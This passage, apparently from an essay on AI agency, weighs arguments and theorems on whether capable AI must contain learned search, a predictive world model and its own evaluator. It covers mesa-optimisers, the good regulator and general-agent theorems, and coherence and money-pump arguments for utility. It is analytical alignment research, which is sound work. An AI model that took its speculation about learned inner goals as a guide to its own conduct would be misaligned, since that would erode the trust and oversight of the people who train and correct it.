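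Ivan Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, rejects the second premise. (Gradient descent is the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that most reduces the error.) He points out that a program's length doesn't indicate how long it takes to run. For example, the shortest sorting program may be one that shuffles a list until it happens to be in order. Human programmers like short programs because their time costs more than the computer's, but a neural network has a fixed amount of computation for each output. Vendrov imagines a network limited to 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications per step and 100 kilobytes of working memory. A search would use some of that computation on options it will discard. He thinks the best use of these resources may well be "a diffuse bundle of heuristics" that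 produces a good answer directly.

Learning a shorter program doesn't make a network smaller, because its designers fix the number of parameters in advance. Wentworth still expects training to find short programs. He argues that a solution that needs few parameters leaves the rest free to vary, so many different settings of the network implement it and training is more likely to find one of them. Vendrov replied that training favours small parameter values, which is different from favouring a short description. He also argued that if most parameters were free, engineers should be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 to a tenth or a hundredth of its size. His understanding in 2022 was that performance collapsed after a reduction of about half.

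Another commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, doubted that this test was fair, because the freedom may lie in combinations of parameters, in which case engineers can't simply delete the spare ones. He had some mathematics suggesting that networks with fewer independent features also have more parameter settings that work nearly as well, which would bring the two kinds of simplicity closer together. Vendrov said that an equivalence between the two kinds would change his mind. This evidence neither establishes nor refutes the second premise.

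Some of the disagreement is about the word "search". Vendrov reserves it for processes that evaluate many candidates, and he calls human problem-solving "not very search-like" because people may directly evaluate only a few dozen. Wentworth's broader definition includes human problem-solving. *Searching for Search* (2022) concedes that alignment researchers don't really know what search is. The number of candidates hardly matters for the middle claim. A system that predicts and scores three well-chosen plans satisfies it just as well as one that compares thirty thousand, and needs much less computation.

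Vendrov's alternative would count against the middle claim only if good heuristics removed the need to compare anything. He offers DeepMind's AlphaStar as a likely case. It plays a complex strategy game at a level he considers superhuman, and he thinks it very probably doesn't evaluate many possibilities before it acts. He is judging from the outside, and nobody can confirm this without looking at what the network computes. He also accepts that a network might learn to search in randomised mazes, where heuristics have few regularities to exploit. After reading Wentworth's account of general-purpose shortcuts, he wrote that he had moved substantially towards expecting search, despite the computation it requires.

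### When is a learned search worth having?

Hubinger and colleagues describe heuristics and search as two ways to narrow down a set of candidate policies. They measure this narrowing in bits, each of which halves the set, so going from 1,024 policies to one takes ten bits. The training program can do the narrowing in advance by tuning the network's responses, or the network can do it later by searching for a response to its current situation.

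In their simplified model, training has P bits to spend on N situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. A network that can do x bits of searching costs f(x) bits to build, and training divides whatever is left among the situations. The total work that goes into each situation is then

(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose that P is 1,000 bits and that a search worth 10 bits in each situation takes 400 bits to build. With 10 situations, training only heuristics puts 100 bits into each, while building the search leaves 60 bits for each plus the 10 from searching, so heuristics alone do better. With 100 situations, heuristics alone provide 10 bits each, while building the search brings the total to 16. The two approaches are equal at 40 situations, which is the 400 bits needed to build the search divided by the 10 bits it provides in each situation.

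More training doesn't change that figure, but it can make the comparison irrelevant. If 15 bits are enough to handle each of the 100 situations, 1,500 bits of training are enough for all of them, without any search. The objection from size is that a very large model, after very long training, may have room to store everything its tasks require. The assumption that every situation needs its own policy is also too strong. One rule about not blocking a doorway works in thousands of buildings, so the number of policies needed is probably much smaller than the number of situations one could list. Hubinger and colleagues call their own model a toy with questionable assumptions.

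Evolution illustrates why great capability might require prediction and evaluation. Natural selection had to prepare plants for a huge range of conditions using fixed responses, so those responses had to be simple. Animals with nervous systems can work out what to do in their current situation, and humans can find good policies in environments that none of their ancestors encountered. But evolution also had to specify the brain indirectly, through DNA, which creates pressure to compress the brain's structure. Gradient descent sets each parameter directly and has no such bottleneck, so the human case is weaker evidence about neural networks than it first appears.

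Even when a search would be the best solution, training might not find it. Gradient descent makes small changes that improve performance, and part of a search may be useless on its own. For example, a routine that lists options doesn't help until something can score them. Hubinger and colleagues call this problem reachability, meaning that there has to be a path to the search along which performance keeps improving, at least approximately. *Decoupling Search and Learning in Neural Net Training* (2025) argues that the same limitation calls for new training methods, because gradient descent settles on one solution and can't explore distant alternatives. Training can reach a search more easily if its parts are useful separately. A language model trained on text about actions and their results benefits from predicting those results long before it uses the predictions to choose anything.

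Several other conditions affect the outcome:

- *Human behaviour in the task.* People plan, so a system that predicts people may have to represent planning, and it might reuse the same machinery for its own choices. Hubinger and colleagues think this could happen wherever people produced the training data.
- *Time.* A penalty on running time encourages training to work out answers in advance. The authors conjecture that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimiser.
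- *Memory.* A system that can save intermediate results has longer to finish a search.
- *Capacity.* A network has to be able to express a search before it can learn one, and a table that learns each answer independently never can.
- *Breadth of the task.* Developers could make learned search less likely by building many narrow systems in place of one general one.

Today's language models meet most of the conditions that favour search. They train on an enormous variety of tasks and on text that people wrote, and their written reasoning lets them save intermediate results. Vendrov objected in 2022 that breaking problems into smaller ones of the same kind favours search only in networks with a loop, which the usual language-model design lacked, but written reasoning weakens that objection. Two other features make search less likely. A model still has a fixed amount of computation for each token,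 and it has a great many parameters in which to store heuristics. Overall, the conditions make learned search plausible in a language model, but we can't calculate from them how likely it is.

### When stored answers run out

Even if the compression argument fails, search could still be necessary for another reason. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* (2024) considers AIs that could greatly speed up science, on the scale of the Manhattan Project or a cure for cancer. Such an AI would have to overcome "many novel and diverse obstacles". Training can't have stored a solution to an obstacle nobody has met, so the AI apparently has to work one out when it meets the obstacle.

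Thane Ruthenis made a similar point in a comment on Wentworth's post. Agents in the real world often face problems whose answers they could not have memorised. When failure is fatal, this creates direct pressure towards general problem-solving. Developers already apply a mild form of that pressure when they avoid repeating training examples. The pressure would be much stronger if they selected systems for success in entirely unfamiliar environments. Ruthenis suspects that human intelligence arose through this kind of selection. Wentworth agreed that he had missed this point. Ruthenis's argument improves on Wentworth's in one respect, because it assumes only that training rewards success and doesn't depend on any preference for short programs.

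But a situation can be new as a whole and familiar in its parts. Almost every chess game reaches a position that has never occurred before, and an experienced player still recognises a weak king or a trapped bishop. The rule "follow the left wall" works even in loop-free mazes that nobody has built yet. A large model could store millions of such rules and combine them in vastly more ways than there are rules. So novelty requires planning only where no combination of stored rules gives a good enough answer. Nobody can reliably tell in advance where that is, and "novel" can easily become a label for whatever a system fails at.

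Feedback is another way to cope with unfamiliar situations. A thermostat compares the temperature with a target and switches the heating on or off, even in weather its designer didn't anticipate. Vendrov suggests that training may favour more elaborate versions, in which controllers set targets for other controllers. The comparison with a target is a simple evaluator, but the thermostat doesn't predict anything. Trial and error, as in evolution, can also work without prediction if the system can tolerate the errors.

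Both alternatives work badly when mistakes do serious damage or their effects arrive late. A thermostat can correct the temperature after a room gets cold, but an engineer has to find a bridge's flaws before it collapses, and a company has to reject a ruinous strategy before it goes bankrupt. In such cases something has to distinguish good actions from bad ones before anyone takes them. If stored rules can't do this, the obvious remaining method is to predict the results of the possible actions and compare them, so this is the most convincing form of the argument from novelty. It covers a narrower set of tasks than "anything new", though large scientific and engineering projects probably include many of them.

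Vendrov doubts that individual search explains what is special about people. He finds it more plausible that humans succeed because language and mimicry let them accumulate knowledge and coordinate on a huge scale. A commenter replied that culture and search both obviously matter. Culture explains how most people can use a solution they could never have found, but not how the first person found it. However, a long series of lucky accidents and small improvements could account for more inventions than the argument from novelty implies.

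### Which claims would follow?

Byrnes's argument from improbable success would establish that an AI that succeeds at many hard tasks acts as if it predicted results and preferred some to others, which is close to the weak claim. Its training alone may explain this behavior. If selection also has to continue inside the finished AI, then the AI must contain an evaluator that affects what it does, which is half of the middle claim. The other half, that the AI contains a predictive model, follows only if it must judge actions before trying them.

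The compression argument would support the middle claim if the learned search works by predicting and scoring results. Wentworth's version partly supports the strong claim, because a search that accepts many goals lets an engineer replace the goal, but it doesn't follow that the engineer could replace the predictor. The argument is also about what training tends to find, so it could show that most capable AIs plan, but not that all of them must.

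The argument from novelty could support a "must" because it concerns what success requires, regardless of how the AI came about. If the argument is sound, the middle claim holds for any AI that reliably succeeds on the first attempt when its stored rules and feedback are not enough. The predictor and the evaluator could still be as hard to separate as they are in Flint's agent. If people also give the AI goals that its training never covered, it has to apply old knowledge to a new goal. Success would then support the half of the strong claim about replacing the evaluator.

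## What do the theorems prove about the predictive model?

The argument from novelty doesn't establish how capable an AI must be, or at what, before it must contain a predictive model. A theorem has to specify both. Researchers have been trying to prove such a theorem since at least 1970, and the recent results are much stronger than the famous one.

### The good regulator theorem

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) wanted to show that anything that controls a complicated system has to model it. They were thinking of air traffic controllers and the brain. If they were right, neuroscientists would only have to ask how the brain models its surroundings, not whether it does.

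Their set-up has three variables. S is the state of the system, say the weather outside a house. R is what the regulator does, say the setting of the heating. S and R together determine the outcome Z, the temperature indoors. The regulator succeeds if it makes the entropy of Z as low as possible. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

It is zero if the same outcome always occurs.

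Suppose that three kinds of weather are equally likely. In two of them the regulator always brings the house to 20 degrees. In the third it tosses a coin to choose between a setting that gives 20 degrees and one that gives 15. The house is then at 20 degrees with probability 5/6 and at 15 with probability 1/6, so the entropy is 0.65 bits. Moving probability from a less likely outcome to a more likely one always lowers the entropy, and always choosing the setting that gives 20 lowers it to zero. In general, an optimal regulator never mixes actions that lead to different outcomes in the same state of the system. It might still mix actions that lead to the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby regard that as unnecessary complexity. A regulator that avoids this complexity takes exactly one action in each state, and they call the rule that matches states to actions a model of the system.

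This is a very loose use of the word "model". If a house is so well insulated that one heating setting keeps it at 20 degrees in any weather, a dial fixed at that setting is a perfect regulator. Its rule assigns the same action to every state, so it counts as a model of the weather, although nobody could learn anything about the weather from it. The proof also lets the regulator observe the state directly, so it doesn't have to infer anything.

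In *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024), Alfred Harwood concludes that the theorem is a neat result about entropy but doesn't reveal much about models. He borrows the example of a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350 degrees Fahrenheit. The room's temperature has very low entropy, but the thermostat is useless. In *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025), Harwood extends the proof to systems where chance also affects the outcome.

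Conant and Ashby were right that feedback can never remove all the variation in an outcome if it starts only after something has gone wrong. For example, a cow's brain responds to a fall in blood temperature by making the body produce heat, but the blood has to cool first. The cow's skin senses cold air earlier, so the body can usually respond before the blood cools.

### A model that the regulator really needs

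Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, first removed the assumption that the regulator sees the state. If it receives only some data X, the simplest optimal regulator behaves as if it works out how likely each state is, given X, and then chooses an action on that basis. But internally it could go straight from data to action, so this version of the theorem proves only the weak claim.

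To prove more, he gave the regulator a memory and a task that the memory helps with. Suppose an agent studies a bent coin in the morning, writes a note, forgets everything else, and bets in the afternoon using only the note. If the bet is always an even-money choice between heads and tails, the note only has to record which side is more likely. It could be the same note whether the evidence pointed to a 0.7 or a 0.9 chance of heads.

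Now suppose that in the afternoon someone offers a ticket that pays 1 if the coin lands heads, and the price could be anything. At a price of 0.8, the agent should buy if the chance of heads is 0.9 and refuse if it is 0.7, so the note has to distinguish those two probabilities. Any other pair of probabilities also has a price between them, so the note must record the exact probability. If the note also has to be as short as possible, it can't contain anything else.

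Wentworth's theorem generalises this. The contents of the memory must be equivalent to the posterior distribution P(S | X), meaning the probability of each state given the earlier data, in some encoding. This holds under four conditions:

- The agent makes optimal decisions.
- Information arrives in at least two rounds, and the agent has to carry something from one to the next.
- The agent stores as little as it can without making worse decisions.
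- The later information can pose enough different problems that any two different posteriors call for different choices in at least one of them.

Unlike the original theorem, this one concerns the inside of the agent. The note is an internal state, and the morning's evidence can affect the bet only through it. If S includes how the world responds to actions, the theorem supports the predictive half of the middle claim.

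Its conditions are demanding, though. One could try to apply it to a language model by treating the training data as the morning, the parameters as the note and the user's request as the afternoon. The variety of requests fits well. But a language model isn't optimal, and it is doubtful that training stores as little as possible, a doubt Vendrov also raised about the compression argument. If the note didn't have to be as small as possible, it could contain the raw results of a thousand coin tosses. The agent could calculate the probability from those results, but might never have done so.

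### The internal model principle

Control theory, the mathematics of keeping machines on course, has a similar result called the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved for linear systems in the 1970s. If a controller must completely remove a recurring disturbance, even when the machine's properties change a little, it has to contain a mechanism that can generate the same kind of signal as the disturbance.

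A car's cruise control is the simplest case. On a long, steady hill, the car needs constant extra throttle to hold its speed. A controller that sets the extra throttle in proportion to the error can't supply this, because the throttle would vanish as soon as the error did. So the controller needs a component that adds up past errors and holds its total when the error reaches zero. That component can produce a constant signal, just as the hill produces a constant pull. To cancel waves that rock a ship every eight seconds, a controller needs a component that can oscillate with the same period.

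The principle applies to the controller's internal structure, which makes it a stronger kind of result than the original good regulator theorem. But the model it requires is tiny. The cruise control contains something that corresponds to the pull of the hill, and nothing that compares the possible outcomes of different actions.

### What a general agent can do

The strongest results concern agents that can pursue many goals. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025; earlier titled *General agents need world models*) proves that if an agent is good enough at a sufficiently varied set of goals, its choices contain an accurate predictive model of its environment, which can be recovered from its policy and goal. The paper contrasts this result with the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour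 needs no internal representation of it.

They make these assumptions about the environment:

- It has a finite number of states and at least two actions.
- The agent always sees the current state.
- The probability P of moving from state s to state s′ after action a depends only on s and a, and never changes.
- The agent can get from any state to any other by some sequence of actions.

A goal requires the agent to reach a certain state, or take a certain action in it, now, at the next time step or eventually. Goals can form sequences, such as "clean the kitchen, then the living room, then return to the charger", and the number of steps in the sequence is the goal's depth, n. Goals can also allow alternatives, such as a repair robot fixing a machine itself or finding an engineer who can.

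The agent is a policy, and its competence has two parameters, the depth n and a failure rate δ. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best chance any agent could have. If the best possible agent would succeed 60% of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 54% of the time. The theorem assumes nothing about how the agent works or how it learned, and it doesn't require the agent's preferences to be consistent.

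### How a choice reveals a probability

For the walker at the junction, route A leads to the café with probability 0.8. An observer who doesn't know this number can find it by giving the walker an either-or goal. The walker must either raise its left hand and then reach the café on at most k of its next ten walks along route A, or raise its right hand and then reach it on more than k.

The walker can affect the result only by choosing which hand to raise, and it has to choose before the first walk. It then has to take route A ten times, returning to the junction after each walk, and the rest depends on chance.

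If k is 7, the walker has a 0.32 chance of reaching the café at most seven times and a 0.68 chance of reaching it more often, so a perfect walker raises its right hand. If k is 8, the chances are 0.62 and 0.38, so it raises its left. The observer sees it switch hands at 8 out of 10 and concludes that the probability is about 0.8. This estimate is rough because, with ten walks, any probability between about 0.74 and 0.84 leads to a switch at 8. With a hundred walks, a switch at 80 narrows the range to between 0.794 and 0.804.

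An imperfect walker may switch at the wrong k, but δ limits how far off it can be. If δ is 0.5, it may raise its right hand when k is 8, because 0.38 is more than half of 0.62. It can't when k is 9, because the chances are then 0.89 and 0.11, and 0.11 is less than half of 0.89. So it has to switch at 8 or 9.

In the formal proof, the raised hands are two different actions. The observer can recover all of the environment's probabilities by repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state. The same algorithm works for every environment and every agent that meet the conditions, and it has no access to the environment, so the information in the recovered model must come from the agent's choices.

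These goals also show why feedback can't replace a model. A walker that adjusts its behaviour as it goes gains nothing, because it must make the important choice before it has any feedback to adjust to. This is a precise version of the earlier point about tasks that require telling good actions from bad ones in advance.

### How accurate is the model?

If P is the true probability and P̂ is the one recovered from the agent's choices, then for any n above 1

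|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

A goal with N walks has depth 2N + 1, because each walk involves two steps (taking the route and arriving somewhere) and the raised hand adds one more. A depth of 51 therefore corresponds to 25 walks. Some cases show how the bound behaves:

| True probability P | Failure rate δ | Depth n | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 51 | 0.105 |
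| 0.5 | 0.9 | 51 | 0.316 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 2,001 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 51 | 0.021 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 22,001 | 0.001 |

If an agent keeps its failure rate at or below 0.9 on long enough goals, its choices determine the probabilities to any desired precision. Even an agent that usually fails at long tasks therefore needs an accurate model.

The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. When the true probability is 0.01, an error of 0.021 is about twice the probability, so the agent might treat the event as impossible or as about three times as likely as it is. Getting within 10% of the true probability requires goals of about 22,000 steps. An agent can therefore be very competent in this sense and still badly misjudge how likely a rare disaster is.

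At the other extreme, the bound is zero if P is 0 or 1. In a world without chance, such as a one-player board game, the observer can therefore recover every transition exactly. This is possible because any agent with δ below 1 must have some chance of success wherever success is possible, so it can never choose an option that is certain to fail when another could succeed.

### Agents with one-step goals

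The bound requires goals with more than one step, and Richens and colleagues prove that this requirement can't be removed. Their second theorem concerns a myopic agent, which only has goals that it must achieve immediately after its first action. Even if such an agent is optimal, its choices put no limit on any individual probability.

A walker that wants to be in the café after one step only has to know which route is more likely to lead there. It chooses route A whether the probabilities for A and B are 0.8 and 0.3 or 0.31 and 0.3. If the routes are equally likely to lead there, either choice is optimal, whatever the probability is. So an observer who sees the walker choose A can't rule out any value for A's probability. A myopic agent like this might still have a detailed model, but it doesn't need one.

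### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested their method in a small random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most five states. They trained agents on records of random behaviour between 500 and 10,000 steps long, with ten agents for each length. They then gave the agents either-or goals of increasing depth and compared the recovered probabilities with the real ones.

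With a maximum goal depth of 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents with the least experience to 0.034 for those with the most. Raising the maximum depth to 600 barely reduced these errors, to 0.155 and 0.031. The remaining error seems to come from the agents' limited experience. An agent with 10,000 steps of experience has tried each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times, and an estimate of a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries is typically off by about 0.03.

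Every agent failed completely at some goals, so its failure rate, as the theorem defines it, was 1 and the bound guaranteed nothing. The method still worked as long as the agents did well on average. This matters in practice because real systems tend to be excellent at some tasks and very bad at others that look just as hard.

But the researchers gave their agents an explicit model to plan with. The recovery algorithm saw only the agents' choices, so the experiment confirms that the algorithm can find a model that is there. It doesn't show that an agent without a built-in model ends up with one. A test on agents trained by model-free reinforcement learning would have been more informative on that question.

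### New goals and new environments

Coping with changes to the environment is a different kind of generality from pursuing new goals in a familiar one, and it requires more knowledge. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model if it performs well under a large enough set of changes to its environment. As the agent gets closer to optimal, its model gets closer to the true one.

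A causal model specifies which things cause which others. Suppose a factory has a warning light and an alarm that always come on together. A robot pursuing goals while the factory runs normally only has to know that they coincide. But if someone removes the bulb, the robot cannot tell whether the alarm will still sound unless it knows which one triggers the other, and it cannot learn that just by observing them together. Richens and colleagues use a similar comparison to argue that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals.

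### Randomness and hidden states

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent never acts at random and always sees the true state, and neither is realistic. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

An agent's predictions are harder to infer from its choices when it chooses randomly. A walker that tosses a coin to decide which hand to raise always succeeds on the either-or goals with probability 0.5. Since no walker can succeed with probability above 1, its failure rate is at most 0.5, even if it knows nothing about route A. Cifuentes therefore requires the failure rate δ to be below 0.5, and the observer looks for the point where the walker becomes more likely to raise its left hand than its right. The guarantee is weaker than for a walker that doesn't choose randomly. For a probability of 0.5, a failure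 rate of 0.1 and 25 walks, the largest possible error rises from 0.105 to about 0.19.

The theorem also holds if the agent can't see which state it is in, even if all states look identical. This is possible because the either-or goals have no time limit. A blindfolded walker that moves at random will eventually take route A from the junction ten times, perhaps without noticing, so it only has to know which hand to raise at the start.

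Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred to what the agent perceives, the blindfolded walker could be optimal without knowing anything about the town. A penalty for taking too long might also make the result false, since moving at random would no longer be good enough. In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav assume instead that someone can reset the environment, at least approximately, and run it again. An agent that is optimal on a rich enough set of goals must then have a predictive model of what it will observe.

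Another of Cifuentes's results reduces what the agent has to be good at. Formally, the goal of reaching the café at most k times in 25 walks consists of every sequence of successes and failures that satisfies it. Together, the two sides of the either-or goal contain all 2^25 sequences, or about 34 million. Cifuentes shows that goals with just two sequences are enough, such as "succeed once or fail eight times in a row".

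Suppose an action succeeds with probability 0.2. An optimal agent would rather bet on seven failures in a row, which have a probability of 0.8^7, or about 0.210, than on a single success. It would choose the single success over eight failures in a row, which have a probability of about 0.168. From these two choices, an observer can infer that the action's probability of success is between 0.188 and 0.204. Richens and colleagues had used similar goals in their experiment, and Cifuentes proved that the error for such goals shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, where n is the depth, rather than the 1/√n of the original bound. Increasing the depth from 100 to 10,000 divides 1/√n by 10 and (log n)/n by 50. So far, the proof of the faster rate covers only deterministic agents.

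### A model in the choices, or in the agent?

Richens and colleagues say they have proved that the agent's policy encodes a predictive model, but not that the agent uses that model to plan. The theorem supports the part of the weak claim about predictions. It implies nothing about an evaluator, since the goal comes from outside the agent.

A lookup table could satisfy the theorem. The experiment's environment has 20 states and 5 actions, which gives 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. With 25 trials, k can take 26 values, so a table needs 52,000 one-bit entries, or about 6.5 kilobytes, to store which hand to raise in every case. Another 400 entries can store which action to take in each state to reach each target state. This table would handle every goal that the proof uses, and an observer could extract an accurate model from it, although it never predicts anything.

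The theorem requires competence at all goals up to depth n, and their number grows so fast that no lookup table could cover them. But the proof uses only part of that competence, so it doesn't show how an agent achieves the rest. To exclude a lookup table, one would have to combine the theorem with a limit on the program's size, as in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*. Even then, a program could calculate each answer without predicting consequences step by step.

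The recovered model also doesn't show what a network computes at any one time. The information in the model must be somewhere in the network, since the network's activations determine its choices. But the observer assembles the model from thousands of separate choices, and the network may use only a small part of the information for each. Researchers still have to look inside the network to find out whether it predicts the consequences of the action it is about to take.

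The method could still be useful for safety. Richens and colleagues suggest that people could extract a model from a capable AI and use it to check the AI's plans in areas they don't understand well. The model would become more accurate as the AI became more capable. But the method requires a very large number of questions. An environment with a million states and ten actions has 10^13 combinations of state, action and next state to ask about, and nobody can list the states of the real world. Richens and colleagues leave more scalable algorithms to future work.

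### Do language models meet the conditions?

A language model accepts goals in words, so it resembles the theorem's agent in the most important respect. It usually chooses tokens at random according to their probabilities, which Cifuentes's version allows if the failure rate is below 0.5. The environment is a bigger obstacle to applying the theorem than this randomness.

If the state of the environment is the text so far, a language model can never return to an earlier state, because each new token makes the text longer. This breaks the assumption that the agent can get from any state to any other. That assumption also fails in much of ordinary life. For example, a model that operates someone's computer can't unsend an email. The people it deals with also learn from what it does, so the probabilities change. The version with resets may fit better, since a user can start a conversation again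 from the same point. But it requires an optimal agent, and no language model is optimal at a wide range of goals.

A language model's failure rate is also hard to determine. The theorem measures success against the best possible agent, and nobody knows how often that agent would succeed at, say, repairing a large program. A good score on a set of programming tasks isn't a substitute, because the bound has to hold for the particular goals that reveal each probability. Nobody seems to have measured a language model's δ, so the theorems don't yet prove that any existing language model contains a predictive model.

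Researchers could measure δ in an artificial world. They could let a language model explore a small environment whose probabilities they know but leave out of the instructions, so that it has to learn them by exploring. They could then give it either-or goals, record its first action for each, and calculate both δ and the error of the recovered predictive model. Success would show that the language model had learned to predict that environment, but not whether it has comparable knowledge of programs, companies or people, because the proof recovers each probability from goals that depend on that probability.

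## What do the theorems prove about the evaluator?

The agent that Richens and colleagues studied gets its goals from outside, as a taxi driver gets an address from each passenger. To be able to reach all of these goals, the agent must have a model of its environment, but it doesn't need its own preferences among them.

People who argue that a capable agent must also have its own ranking of outcomes usually rely on older results from economics and statistics. These results derive a score for each outcome from someone's choices, provided those choices are consistent.

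### Utilities from consistent choices

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when a single scale of numbers can describe someone's preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), sets out the four conditions, or axioms:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
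- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it still prefers X when both lotteries have the same chance of producing Z instead.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and another mixture is worse than Y.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if we can assign each outcome a number, called its utility, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

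An observer can find these numbers by offering choices. Suppose a walker likes the café best, the park less, and going home in the rain least. The observer sets the café at 10 and home at 0, then offers either a guaranteed visit to the park or a lottery that leads to the café with probability p and home otherwise. If the walker is indifferent when p is 0.4, the park's utility is 0.4 × 10 = 4. If the walker's preferences satisfy the axioms, the same numbers predict its other choices. For example, it must prefer an even chance of café or home, worth 5, to a guaranteed visit to the park. The values 10 and 0 are arbitrary. With the café at 100 and home at 20, the park would be at 52 and every prediction would be the same.

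Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. The statistician Leonard Savage later derived them from preferences too. Someone who would rather win a prize if it rains than win the same prize if it stays dry treats rain as more likely than not. If a person's preferences satisfy a longer list of axioms, an observer can work out both the probabilities and the utilities from enough such comparisons.

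Both theorems concern what an observer can calculate. An agent with a stored response to every possible offer could satisfy all the axioms without representing what anything is worth. As a commenter on Thornley's post put it, "To decision theory, agents are black boxes." So even a language model with perfectly consistent measured preferences would satisfy only the weak claim. The theorems also don't show that capable agents satisfy the axioms, and Richens and colleagues cite evidence that current agents don't.

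### Does inconsistency cost anything?

The usual reason to expect consistency is that inconsistency wastes resources. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* repeats AI researcher Steve Omohundro's example of someone who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland. If each taxi ride costs $20, this person can spend $60 and end up where they started.

Such a person follows a dominated strategy, meaning another available strategy is better in some respect they care about and worse in none. The argument is that a sufficiently advanced AI won't follow dominated strategies, but any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to, so advanced AIs should behave like expected utility maximisers.

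Thornley objects that no theorem links avoiding dominated strategies to maximizing expected utility. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage don't involve dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments show that someone with inconsistent probabilities will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money, which is a dominated strategy, but they only constrain beliefs. The complete class theorem connects undominated policies with expected utility, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. The remaining arguments are money pumps, like the one about taxis, and they need further assumptions.

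Thornley concentrates on Completeness. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will take whichever pot has a dollar added. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose after a dollar is added to the egg. This person's preferences have a gap that we can't represent by giving each object a single number.

The money pump for such an agent has two steps. The agent owns the egg, and someone offers to swap it for the album. The same person then offers to return the egg in exchange for the album and a dollar. The agent has no preference against either swap, but if it accepts both, it has its egg back and is a dollar poorer.

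The agent can escape the money pump by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the egg, it keeps the album. This rule never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. A simpler rule, which Thornley attributes to Wentworth, is to swap only for something strictly better. That rule also avoids this money pump, but it can miss a gain, because the agent would refuse to swap the egg for the album even if it could then swap the album for the egg plus a dollar.

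The objection also applies to the other axioms. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has published money-pump arguments for all four axioms, but those for Transitivity, Independence and Continuity assume Completeness.

One commenter on Thornley's post argued that an agent with this rule comes to look as if it had complete preferences, because once it has swapped the egg for the album, an observer sees it treating them as equally good. Another pointed out that the swap shows only that the agent doesn't strictly prefer the egg, not what it would do in a fresh choice. Thornley said he was still working out his view.

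The rule also has drawbacks. One commenter noted that the agent needs memory to follow it, and might get better results by using that memory for something else. She also doubted that the rule would protect an agent from clever opponents who control its options. Another commenter gave reasons why an AI might have gaps in its preferences anyway. Ranking everything could take too much computation, or the AI could copy the gaps in human preferences. Developers might also train it to do nothing in unfamiliar situations.

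Thornley's objection refutes the claim that theorems force advanced agents to maximise expected utility, but it is weaker against the claim that these agents rank outcomes. An agent with gaps in its preferences still prefers the egg to the egg minus a dollar, and a partial ranking is enough for an evaluator. The agent also still faces practical pressure not to waste money on taxis, although that pressure comes from what things cost in a particular environment, and no theorem guarantees it.

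### The twitching robot

Perfect consistency can also be trivial. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) describes an argument by the AI researcher Rohin Shah about a creature that only twitches on the ground. We can assign the creature a utility function that equals 1 if it does what it actually does in each situation, and 0 otherwise. The creature then maximises its utility perfectly, as would a rock with a utility function defined the same way.

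AI Impacts accepts this but argues that pressure towards consistency can make goal-directed behaviour more likely, even if it rules nothing out. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* suggests asking when it is a good idea to model something as a maximiser. It is not a good idea for a twitching robot, because writing down the robot's utility function would require already knowing every twitch. A chess program's utility can be described far more briefly as "win the game", and that description helps to predict its moves in positions nobody has seen.

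A theorem can exclude the twitching robot's utility function by restricting what the agent is allowed to care about. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* assumes that only the final state matters. Suppose an agent can travel between the three Californian cities or stay where it is each day, and it only matters where it spends the last night. On the last day, its policy is to go from San Jose to San Francisco, from San Francisco to Oakland, and from Oakland to San Jose. If the first choice is optimal, San Francisco must be at least as good as the other two cities. The other two choices imply the same about Oakland and San Jose. So the policy is optimal only if all three cities are equally good, and then every policy is optimal.

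A policy of always staying put fails in the same way, because each city would have to be the best, but a policy of going to Oakland from everywhere passes. In general, the theorem excludes exactly those policies whose inconsistent choices link all the final states in a chain of equalities. The proof also extends to nearly optimal policies.

This result depends on giving no reward for what happens along the way. If the agent could also get a reward for each taxi ride, any policy would again be optimal for some set of rewards. The same issue had come up between Thornley and a commenter who argued that only outward behaviour matters. Thornley imagined an agent that pays to swap vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. The agent is wasting money if it cares about flavours, but it may be getting what it wants if it cares about sequences of trades.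 Nobody can predict whether it will stop trading without making an assumption about what its preferences are about.

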